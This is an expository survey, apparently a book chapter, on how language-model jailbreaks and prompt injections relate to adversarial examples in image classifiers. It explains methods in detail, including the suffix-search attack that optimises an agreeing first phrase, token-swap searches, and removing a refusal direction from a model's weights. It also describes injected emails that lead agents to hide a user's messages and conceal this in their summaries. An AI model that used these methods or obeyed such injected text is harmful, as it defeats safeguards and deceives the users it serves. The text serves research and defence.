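Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past them. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's count, but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

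Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and considers the jailbreak minor. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. The margin was wide. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" shortly after its release, the system handed the question to a less capable model. If an attacker gets only requests in this margin past the classifier, the classifier has made an error by its own settings, but arguably not by the purpose of the policy, since the replies may do no harm.

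Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling a jailbreak of its product minor, but its argument illustrates a real difference from adversarial examples. The seriousness of a jailbreak can change with what other programs can do, while labelling a panda "gibbon" is an error however many other classifiers make the same mistake. On the draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards, a jailbreak rates zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond the tools already available. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

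### One model as both chatbot and classifier

The language model and the safeguard classifier can also be the same network. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for possible misuse straight after it replies. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, including 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may have missed some misuse.

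According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude's assessments of these conversations go to reviewers and do not block anything, so a user who gets a forbidden answer has succeeded whatever the assessment. A user who also wants to stay unnoticed has to make the same model, with the same weights, fail at two different tasks. It has to break its policy and then misclassify the conversation in which it did so.

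### Prompt injection

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, edit code or book appointments. It receives both the user's request and the material it works on as text. Prompt injection exploits this, because instructions in an email can affect the agent in much the same way as instructions from the user.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. Text in a marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No developer forbids its model to mark messages as read. The action is wrong because the user did not want it, and he may not discover it until he has missed the deadline.

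In some ways this is closer to an adversarial example than to a jailbreak. Let u be the user's request, d the honest material, and d′ the same material with the attacker's text in it. The user wants the agent to do the same thing in both cases:

f(u, d′) should have the same effect as f(u, d)

The attacker changes part of the input while the right behaviour stays the same, as when he alters a photograph. He is also limited, but in where he can write rather than how much he can change. He controls his own email but not the user's request. A tester can specify the unwanted action beforehand, so a program can check for it. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks in 39 of their 41 scenarios. In most of them, a language model also judged whether the agent's final message hid what had happened.

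The condition is too simple for some ordinary tasks. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the agent should change the calendar. If the user asks it to follow the installation guide on a web page, it has to carry out instructions it finds in the data. An agent that ignored everything it read would be safe from prompt injection but useless, like a model that refuses every request. What the agent should accept from the data depends on what the user would want, which the user has rarely spelled out.

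Dziemian and colleagues tested agents from 13 models released in 2025 in a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent perform the unwanted action and usually also keep the agent from mentioning it in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

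Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who can respond to what the agent does. Successes also kept rising in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

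Prompt injection can also overlap with jailbreaking. For example, an attacker's text could lead a programming agent to put a backdoor in the user's software. This harms the user, and many developers' policies would forbid it even if the user had asked for it.

### Misled graders and moderators

Some of the scenarios in the competition involved agents that worked with a website's moderation tools. Suppose a forum has a language model decide which posts to remove, and a spammer words his post so that the model approves it. He might add innocent phrases or an instruction to the model. The second method is prompt injection, but with either one the model wrongly approves a post that still advertises the same thing, which is the same problem that spam filters face.

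In the test of the Constitutional Classifiers prototype, a language model graded each answer that the testers obtained against a list of points that a harmful answer would probably contain. An answer counted towards a payment if it scored at least half as much as one from an unrestricted model. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited this grader. Some asked for a harmless version of the forbidden question, and some obtained very long replies that gained points through their length. Many of these answers were less dangerous than their scores suggested.

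Let Ĵ be the automatic grader's verdict and J the verdict of a careful expert. The testers had found inputs for which

Ĵ(x, f(x)) = 1 and J(x, f(x)) = 0

The grader was wrong, but the chatbot may not have broken any rule. The victim was Anthropic, which paid out $95,000 in the programme. A grader can also make the opposite mistake and miss harmful answers.

The testers were paid for high scores and looked for the easiest way to get them, which isn't necessarily cheating. Training an attacking program on an automatic judge's verdicts creates the same incentive. In Hu and colleagues' policy test, for instance, the attacker succeeded whenever Llama Guard classified the replies as unsafe, so it could improve either by getting more harmful replies or by finding harmless ones that Llama Guard misclassified.

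### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games. ("Policy" here means a strategy for choosing moves.) They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also worked on programs it had not been designed for, and human experts learned it and beat top programs without a computer's help.

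The attacker plays ordinary legal moves against KataGo, and there is no original game to make a small change to. KataGo also breaks no developer's rule by losing. But its mistakes are as definite as a mislabelled image of a panda, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

A program can work out the winner of any finished game of Go, so researchers don't need a budget to keep the right answer fixed. Unlike either of the two formulas, Go therefore combines an attacker who has no budget with a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's policy. The contest to tell birds from bicycles tried to do the same for pictures, but had to rely on human judges.

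A loss alone does not show that KataGo was attacked, because a stronger player also wins by getting its opponent to make mistakes. But the programs that beat KataGo were poor players by ordinary standards, which is evidence of an attack. KataGo's ability against normal opponents did not predict how badly it would do against these programs.

Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had trained against the method, and the main weakness remained. KataGo could not find the right moves in these positions, whereas a jailbroken model can do the forbidden task.

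### Three thought experiments

Some language models are trained only on Internet text, and their developers set no rules for them. If a user asks such a model how to cut down a stop sign and it explains, its answer might be identical to a jailbroken chatbot's, but it is not a jailbreak because there is no rule to judge it against. If the request is for something worse, the answer may still be as dangerous as a jailbroken chatbot's.

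Developers keep some models that have almost no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. Sharma and colleagues used "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. To measure how well a jailbreak had worked, they compared every answer that the testers obtained with what such a model wrote.

It is harder to decide whether a model without rules can make a wrong prediction. If someone puts a page of false geography in front of a question about the capital of France, the model may answer "Lyon". The answer is false, but the model was trained to continue text plausibly, and a page full of errors may well continue with another error. The "true label", and therefore whether this is an adversarial example, depends on whether someone decides that the model is supposed to state facts or to imitate documents.

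Suppose a government-owned company trains its chatbot to deny that a famine took place, and a student gets an accurate account by rewording her question. By definition, she has jailbroken the chatbot, and a developer who reduced the attack success rate to zero would have made the censorship complete. Judging a chatbot by this definition shows how well its developer can enforce its rules, but not whether anyone else should want them enforced.

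A much milder dispute of this kind arose over Fable 5. Anthropic planned to lower the quality of the model's answers to people who seemed to be developing competing language models, without telling them. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI. Anthropic dropped it the day after the announcement and said that it would openly pass such requests to a weaker model instead. Under the original plan, a model that gave these users its best answer would have broken the policy. A researcher who found a wording that restored the good answers would have jailbroken the model and also made it more accurate.

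Finally, suppose that a chemistry teacher asks how to store her supplies, and the model's answer includes details about a weapon, which its policy forbids. The condition J(x, f(x)) = 1 holds, but she was not trying to get anything forbidden. Similarly, a classifier that mislabels a photograph taken in fog makes an ordinary error, but the same pixels would be an adversarial example if someone had produced them to fool it. Both terms refer to an intention that nobody can determine from the input.

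The developer has the same fault to repair whether or not the teacher meant harm. The teacher's intention matters more for estimating how often the fault will occur. Accidents happen as often as ordinary users send such questions, while an attacker who finds a question that works can send it again and tell other people.

Sometimes safeguards fail without anyone having to get past them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months in its contractors' conversations with its models. During that time, a contractor could have received a forbidden answer without fooling a classifier.

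## How attack methods passed from classifiers to language models

Qi and colleagues could use PGD on a chatbot because it accepted pictures, whose pixels they could adjust. Most people who attack chatbots can only use text. Researchers took about ten years to go from altering pictures to writing a program that could find text to stop a chatbot from refusing. They started with text classifiers, where, unlike with chatbots, each input has a correct label.

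### From pixels to letters

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a neural network that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four categories. In a story about the anniversary of a South African township, they changed "mood" to "mooP". The network then classified the story as science and technology instead of world news, though a reader would see only a typing error.

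The network receives each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. An attacker can calculate the gradient for this row, but he can't follow it in small steps as PGD does, because no character is 3 per cent of the way from "d" to "P". HotFlip instead uses the gradient to compare complete swaps. Replacing character a with character b changes the loss by roughly

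∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters in the row. A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every character at every position. Without it, the attacker would have to run the network once for each possible swap, or about 69,000 times for a story of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 70.

The program makes a promising swap, recalculates the gradient and looks for another. It keeps several versions of the story in case the best first swap doesn't lead to a successful attack. It could change at most 10 per cent of the characters (an ℓ0 budget), and it fooled the network on most stories. People sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.7 against 87.5 per cent), so the correct labels usually still applied.

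Attacks that changed whole words were harder. If the attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and the attack then worked on just 2 per cent of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The requirement to preserve meaning ruled out nearly every word swap, whereas an attacker can alter an image in many ways even with a small budget for pixel changes.

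### Triggers that work on any input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) avoided this difficulty by leaving the original text alone and adding a few words in front of it. The researchers wanted the same words to work on every input, so their program averaged the loss over a batch of texts, then went through the added words from left to right and used HotFlip's estimate to pick likely replacements for each. Three unrelated words were enough to make a classifier label most positive film reviews negative. The team barred the program from using words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review might make the review itself slightly more positive.

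An attacker needs access to the model only while searching for such a trigger. Afterwards, anyone can paste it at the start of a text. The triggers often worked on other models too, so an attacker could search for them on his own model, much as Biggio and colleagues had trained a stand-in for a PDF detector in 2013.

The team then tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A text generator has no wrong label to aim for, and no single sentence is a sensible continuation of every input, so Wallace and colleagues replaced the label with a collection of target texts. They wrote about thirty racist statements, which proved to be enough, and searched for a trigger that made GPT-2 more likely to produce them. With the trigger, GPT-2 also produced racist text of its own, even after openings unrelated to race. A search method designed for classifiers had changed what a language model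 wrote, though this was not a jailbreak, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything.

### Robust models or weak attacks

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the existing text attacks mostly failed on them. Carlini and colleagues tested two recent attacks, ARCA and GBDA. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens in the user's part of a conversation, and an attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA's best success rate was 84 per cent against GPT-2 but only 8 per cent against Vicuna, an open chatbot that had some safety training.

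Part of the difficulty came from the chat format. Chatbot software adds its own marker after the user's message, so the attacker does not control the text immediately before the reply. The attacker did control that text in earlier experiments with ARCA.

Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find inputs that worked. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia after which the next word was almost certain. After "Barack", for example, a model nearly always writes "Obama". They put a short string of tokens in front of each passage and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They tried every possible string, or a million random ones if there were too many. A few strings changed the next word. If the string contains an opening bracket, for instance, the model may close the bracket after "Barack" instead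 of writing the surname.

For each test, they then picked an answer that about one string in a million produced, and had each attack search for any string that produced it. The answers were harmless. Since every test had a known solution, a strong attack should have passed them all. The table gives the percentage of tests each attack passed, first using as many tokens as the known solution and then using more.

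| Tokens allowed | Trying strings one by one | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

The team made the tests by trying strings one by one, so that method necessarily passes all of them. The ARCA and GBDA attacks usually missed the known solutions, so their failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

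The tests do not prove that Vicuna was vulnerable. The team ran them only on GPT-2, because trying a million strings on a larger model takes too much computation, and making a model close a bracket is a different task from making a chatbot swear. Attacks with pictures gave better evidence. Some chatbots that accept pictures are built on Vicuna and convert each picture into the same kind of numbers that represent words inside the model. When Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on the pictures, they always obtained the toxic text within their limit of 500 steps. Some set of numbers could therefore make Vicuna misbehave, but nobody knew whether any actual words would do the same. The team conjectured that a better text attack would find such words.

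### An agreeing first phrase

Later the same year, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Two of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, had also worked on the earlier tests. The team's program leaves the user's forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, which it keeps changing until the model complies.

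The program first needs an objective to optimise. The attacker wants J(x, f(x)) = 1, where the judge J decides whether the reply breaks the policy. But J, often a human, assesses only the finished text, so there is no gradient to show which token of the suffix to change. The model also chooses the tokens of its reply one at a time, and gradients do not pass through those choices.

Zou and colleagues used a substitute. For each request they chose a phrase t that agrees and repeats what the user wants, such as "Sure, here is how to cut down a stop sign", and made the model more likely to begin with it. The loss is

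L(x) = −log p(t | x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and tᵢ is the i-th token of the phrase. Because the phrase is fixed in advance, the model can calculate all these probabilities in one run, and the loss has a gradient. The problem is again a targeted attack on a classifier, where the labels are the possible next tokens and the target is the agreeing phrase.

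Suppose, using invented numbers, that the phrase has ten tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.001, because it normally refuses, but once it has begun to agree it gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.001 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.0004, and the loss (using natural logarithms) is 7.9. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 without affecting the rest reduces the loss to 1.6. In a case like this, the search reduces the loss almost entirely by making the first token more likely, because that is where the model either agrees or refuses.

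The substitute works because a model tends to continue a reply in the way it began. Carlini and colleagues had already found that when a reply opened with harmful words, the model produced more of them without further help from the attacker.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the chosen one might be unlikely even from a model willing to help. It would also suit only that request. Targeting the word "Sure" alone is too broad, because a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke also makes "Sure" more likely. Repeating the request in the target phrase keeps the model on the subject.

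"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" borrowed the idea of a trigger that works on any input. The search was for a single suffix that would make several open models comply with 25 forbidden requests. The resulting suffixes got open chatbots to comply with most forbidden requests. They also worked on commercial chatbots, though success varied widely between companies' models. Success was highest on OpenAI's models, perhaps because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's output.

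The choice of objective may have mattered as much as the new search method. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020, did nearly as well on Vicuna when Zou and colleagues gave it the same agreeing phrases. It did much worse on Llama 2, which was harder to attack.

### When the phrase and the breach come apart

A model can begin its reply with the target phrase and still give the attacker nothing useful. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna produced the required obscenity, then said it was only joking and its developers had programmed it to be polite. This counted as a success because the check covered only the toxic words. In other cases the model does try to answer the request, but the answer is useless. When an altered picture led a small model to explain how to get away with murder, the first step it gave was to find out where the victim lived. Rando and colleagues complain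 that many automatic judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless.

The opposite mistake, counting a successful attack as a failure, is harder to notice. A model might start directly with the first step, or give a stern warning and then answer in full. Either reply breaks the policy, but the target phrase may still be very unlikely, so the program gives the suffix a poor score and may discard it.

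Zou and colleagues also found that a lower loss did not always serve the attacker's aim. For about the first half of a run, the loss fell and the suffix worked increasingly well on models that the program had not used. After that, the loss kept falling slightly but the suffix worked less well on those other models, apparently because the program was exploiting peculiarities of the models it was using. An image attack can overfit in the same way, but its loss is still tied to the error that the attacker wants from the classifier under attack.

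### The cost of searching through text

The number of possible suffixes alone doesn't explain why it is hard to find one that works. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible versions, but a picture has far more and is much easier to attack.

The main difficulty is that tokens are discrete. PGD changes each pixel value only slightly, so the gradient predicts the result fairly well. Replacing one token with another is a large change, and the gradient may predict its effect poorly. Some attacks search through blends of tokens, as if text were continuous, and convert the result to real tokens at the end. GBDA works roughly this way. In tests by Zou and colleagues, two such methods never got a model to produce an exact target string.

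Their own program relies on the gradient only as much as HotFlip did. At each step there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The program uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, runs the model on 512 drawn from that list, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. AutoPrompt differs mainly in choosing one position in advance and testing swaps only there, so it can use a whole step on a token that was not worth changing.

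A standard run takes 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one short suffix. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of why such attacks are too slow and computationally demanding to be dependable. With images, a few dozen gradient steps are often enough. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 to test their CIFAR-10 networks, so the text attack needs about 6,400 times as many evaluations, each on a much larger model.

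Even with that much computation, the search uses little of the information that makes image attacks efficient. Rando and colleagues describe it as close to random search. It also changes only one token at a time, which makes some improvements nearly impossible to reach. For example, turning a blunt request into a plausible story requires replacing most of the words together, and a text with only half of them replaced is likely to work less well than either the request or the story.

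### People against programs

People can't fool a good image classifier by adjusting pixels by hand, because they can't tell which of a photograph's thousands of values to raise or lower, and each change is too small to see. PGD calculates which changes to make, so it fooled classifiers far better than people could.

This was unusual for computer security. Nasr and colleagues point out that the best attacks on software and cryptography have nearly always come from people using programs as tools. The exceptions are simple search tasks, such as guessing passwords. Researchers who moved from images to language models expected another search problem and built automatic attacks for it, but experts working by trial and error kept outperforming those attacks.

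The suffix experiments showed a small sign of this. Some requests still failed on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the suffix attached. A team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording the human-readable part of each one, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

People have an advantage over automated search in writing text attacks because they know how to persuade, and language models learned from human writing. Rando and colleagues list methods that work but are hard to optimise automatically, including role-play, building up a request over a long conversation and con artists' tricks. These three depend on the meaning of whole passages, while a gradient search compares single tokens.

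Nasr and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025. More than 500 people entered an online contest to attack defended models. On a selected set of scenarios, the entrants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent. The program therefore missed attacks that somebody could find, but the result doesn't show that a typical entrant was better than the program, because it counts the successes of the whole group. The program was much more capable than a suffix search because it used a language model to suggest changes to the text.

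### Attackers that are language models

A language model used as the attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph at once, which avoids the worst limitation of changing single tokens, and it needs no gradient from its target. If the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, any score can serve as the reward. It can therefore optimize for the judge's verdict directly instead of for an agreeing first phrase, though it may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepMind used reinforcement learning in 2022 to train Gopher to provoke a chatbot.

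*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published attempt of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5, mainly to find prompt injections, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Two of the lead researchers, Eric Wallace and Nikhil Kandpal, had worked on the universal triggers in 2019.

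In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting an agent to leak private data, and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email. It writes an attack, tries it on the agent, reads what the agent did and revises the text. Only the final version counts. Other programs reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach. Training rewards GPT-Red if the agent carries out the harmful action, and rewards the agent for resisting and finishing its proper task.

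The agent's response partly replaces the gradient used in attacks on images, because it helps the attacker choose what to change. In a separate OpenAI test, an untrained attacker given the same number of tries succeeded more often when it could learn from each failure than when it started each attempt from scratch.

The training has the same structure as adversarial training for image classifiers, except that PGD is a fixed procedure, while GPT-Red learns how to attack. In early experiments with only one agent to attack, the attacker often used a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI got more variety by training it against many agents with different weaknesses.

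For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward is a score for how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI had to rule out requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because these would have earned GPT-Red an easy reward.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that language models wrote against GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without seeing the agent, and better when it could test its attempts. GPT-Red did best by a wide margin. After practising on a simulation, it also manipulated a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

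This is good evidence that automatic attackers have caught up with the average competitor in prompt injection, though it comes from the company that built the attacker. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with the best people. Dziemian and colleagues report that entrants varied widely in experience and that a few skilled ones had a disproportionate effect on the results. The entrants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, so they too could try several versions first. But they could not train for months on the task or see the probabilities that the target assigned to each token, which GPT-Red often received. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may think of kinds of attack, or whole situations, that it misses.

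The comparison also leaves out jailbreaks, where people's lead had been most obvious. GPT-Red trained on jailbreaks, but it competed with people only on prompt injection, where a program can usually check whether the agent took the harmful action. It is harder to score whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. The gap may have closed for jailbreaks too, but this experiment didn't test that.

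Developers still recruit people to find attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the same prompt-injection competition in 2026, the latest in August, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Experts also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers.

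## Whether the two failures have the same cause

The programs that attack chatbots grew out of programs that attack image classifiers, so both may exploit the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues supplied the main premises of this argument, which has three steps:

1. For almost any trained neural network and any behaviour, an attacker can construct an input that produces the behaviour.
2. A chatbot is still a neural network after safety training.
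3. An attacker can therefore construct an input that makes the chatbot comply when it should refuse, so a jailbreak is an adversarial example for the behaviour "refuse".

Step 1 is a generalisation from experiments, mostly on pictures, and it has exceptions. For example, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still labels about three quarters of the test pictures correctly under attack, as long as the attacker keeps the changes to each picture within the usual limit.

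Step 2 is true, but a neural network can be trained against attacks. Carlini and colleagues were pessimistic only about safety training that doesn't account for optimised inputs. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, so that description no longer fits every chatbot's safety training.

Step 3 does not follow from the premises, which show only that an attacker can get a forbidden answer with an optimised input. Other people may get one in a different way. The early ChatGPT users who claimed to be researchers did not optimise anything, and Carlini and colleagues distinguish such "social-engineering" from their own inputs.

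The argument also doesn't explain why optimised inputs work. We have to look at what goes wrong in each failure to find out whether the two have the same cause.

### Why classifiers fail

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed the problem to extreme non-linearity. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Many tiny changes to the input can then add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear classifier. The main evidence was that the fast gradient sign method, which is exact only for linear models, worked on a wide variety of networks.

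*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this account's assumption that a network is linear around a picture. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, within which the output changes in exact proportion to the input. If the assumption held, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece. Instead, they lay in different pieces, and the network changed from piece to piece more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the linear account, but a looser version may survive, since a line with many slight bends can still be almost straight.

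Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over pictures. It is also robust if it remains useful after the worst change within the budget:

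E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. For instance, pictures of frogs might contain a faint pattern of pixels that pictures of trucks lack. A person would not notice the pattern, but a network that learned it would label more pictures correctly, and an attacker could fool the network by adding the pattern to a picture of a truck.

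To show that such features exist, the team took pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and picked a random class for each. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in the chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

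In a harder version, all pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people see would then label real dogs as cats. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify ordinary pictures. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

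Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and confirmed the main result, but found that it doesn't cover every adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data that all the classifiers had learned; otherwise it had found a blind spot in one set of weights, which they call an "adversarial bug". Attacks with very small budgets found many bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data.

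The bugs were also fragile. The team searched for adversarial pictures that would not work on the copies, then flipped, cropped or slightly rotated them. The attacked classifier went back to the correct label for about 86 per cent of these pictures, compared with less than 5 per cent of ordinary PGD pictures.

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This happens often, and it makes the concepts overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and an image classifier, and concludes more cautiously that superposition is at least one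 of the causes. Of the explanations so far, this one extends most naturally to language models, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to images. But an experiment on an image classifier can't show that superposition is why a gibberish suffix works on a chatbot.

### Why refusals fail

Theories of jailbreaks start from how developers train chatbots. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two explanations. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, which makes a refusal an implausible continuation.

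The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned from the Internet to read a simple code, but never have seen a refusal of a request written in it.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. At least one of the attacks worked on each request in a set taken from the developers' own red teaming. This shows that the theory predicts well which attacks will work, but it is less direct evidence of what happens inside the models.

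Recent results fit the idea of mismatched generalisation. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. Four gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but all seven gave some when the requests were disguised, for instance with ciphers, unusual characters or foreign languages.

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result, called a direction, records how much each number differs on average between the two groups. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one such direction largely controlled whether a model refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025)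 reports that when they removed this direction from the model's weights, the model stopped refusing but kept its other abilities. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that Arditi and colleagues also found that optimised suffixes suppress the direction. It also cites later studies that found several independent refusal directions, so a single direction does not fully explain refusal.

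A related theory is that safety training mainly affects the beginning of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Qi and others, compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training gave fairly harmless replies when the researchers started them with a refusal.

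*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes the reverse experiment on a small Qwen model. The model refused all 100 harmful requests when it wrote its own replies, but complied with 97 of them when the attacker wrote the opening words. This helps explain why Zou's team could get whole answers from chatbots by optimising only for an agreeing first phrase.

### Harmful requests that a model recognises

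A model might comply with a harmful request because it wrongly classifies the request as harmless, or despite classifying it correctly. Only the first is the kind of wrong prediction that image classifiers make. Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in three open chatbots, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

They examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the tokens that chat software adds after it. At the end of the request, the activations mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the added tokens, they mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Without the added tokens, Llama 3 refused 58.9 per cent of harmful requests instead of 96 per cent.

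The team then computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either to the activations could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone did not show that the directions were different. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for harmless requests in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model decline a request without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

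Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the same models. Because the detector reads the model's activations, its results show the percentage of these prompts for which the jailbroken model still represented the request as harmful.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Jailbreak template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
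| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

Suffixes, the attack most like PGD, almost never changed the model's correct assessment of the request. Persuasive rewording, which people might also use on one another, often made that assessment wrong.

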